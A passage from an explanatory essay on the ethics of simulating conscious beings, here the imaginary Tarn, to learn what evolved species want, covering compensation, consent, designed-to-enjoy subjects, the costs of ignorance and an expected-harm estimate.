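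Bradley and Saad doubt that compensation removes the wrong. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he could not justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Making a later version of Emma happy also does nothing for an earlier one whom the company deleted. Still, a Tarn who starves and then lives a thousand good years is much better off than one who starves and then ceases to exist. Compensation is most convincing when it goes to the individual who suffered and she would accept the bargain afterwards.

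Consent is also a problem, because nobody can agree in advance to being created, and animals cannot give informed consent at all. A Tarn who knew about the study might also behave differently. If the Tarn are within reach, real volunteers could agree to let the investigators copy them and erase the copies' memory of the agreement. But Bradley and Saad point out that people change, so consent at one time does not guarantee consent later. For example, a copy might well withdraw its consent after living through ten years of famine.

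The investigators could try to create subjects who enjoy being studied. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft designed to take intense pleasure in plunging into the Sun. They object that its makers may have given it too little self-respect and no real chance to revise its values. Bostrom and Shulman say that nobody should make a mind that will probably suffer, even one that would be glad to exist. Designing subjects to enjoy the study would also defeat its purpose, because a Tarn designed to enjoy famine would not show what evolved Tarn want.

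### The harm that ignorance does

A civilisation that refuses to run simulations will still affect others. It might settle a moon that the Tarn want left bare, or give them help they resent. Bostrom thinks a guest may have a moral reason to follow the rules of a house even when they seem odd, but a guest has to know the rules to follow them. In Saad's example, a simulation would reveal a psychological treatment that reduced suffering by 1% for trillions of future people, and failing to find it would be a catastrophe.

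Bradley and Saad are sceptical of such arguments because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders to benefit their own group. That warning applies less directly to investigators who want to help other species, but they could still be too quick to sacrifice the simulated ones. They might also misuse the results, since someone who knows exactly what the Tarn want can manipulate them as well as help them. Saad warns that a totalitarian regime could use simulations of changing values to make its own values permanent.

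Whether such simulations can be defended depends heavily on the kind of study, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that knowing what evolved species want would spare a trillion real beings some serious harm. A survey of 10,000 evolutionary histories would contain at least 10¹⁹ suffering animals. Even with only a 1% chance that simulated animals feel anything, the expected number of victims is at least 10¹⁷, or a hundred thousand for each real being that benefits. The survey would be very hard to defend unless an animal's suffering counted for very little or far more real beings benefited. Asking a single well-treated model of a Tarn one question about moons would be much easier to defend.

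Defenders of a detailed simulation would therefore have to show that the answer could change what the civilisation does, that real species or coarser models could not provide it, and that the likely benefit outweighs the remaining harm. A serious chance that simulated Tarn are conscious is enough to demand this justification, so opponents don't have to prove that they are. But opponents would have to show that too much harm would remain even with safeguards, and that acting in ignorance would not be worse. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) discusses Thomas Metzinger's call for a global moratorium on research that could create artificial experience. To extend such a ban to every study of wants, opponents would need to explain why even very simple models are too dangerous.

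Investigators who hope to cooperate with distant civilisations have another reason for restraint. Many of those civilisations may consist largely of digital minds, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such civilisations may judge others by how they treat digital minds. The investigators' choices may also be evidence of what similar civilisations do. If so, starving simulated Tarn to learn what potential partners want is evidence that those partners are starving simulations of the investigators' own species.
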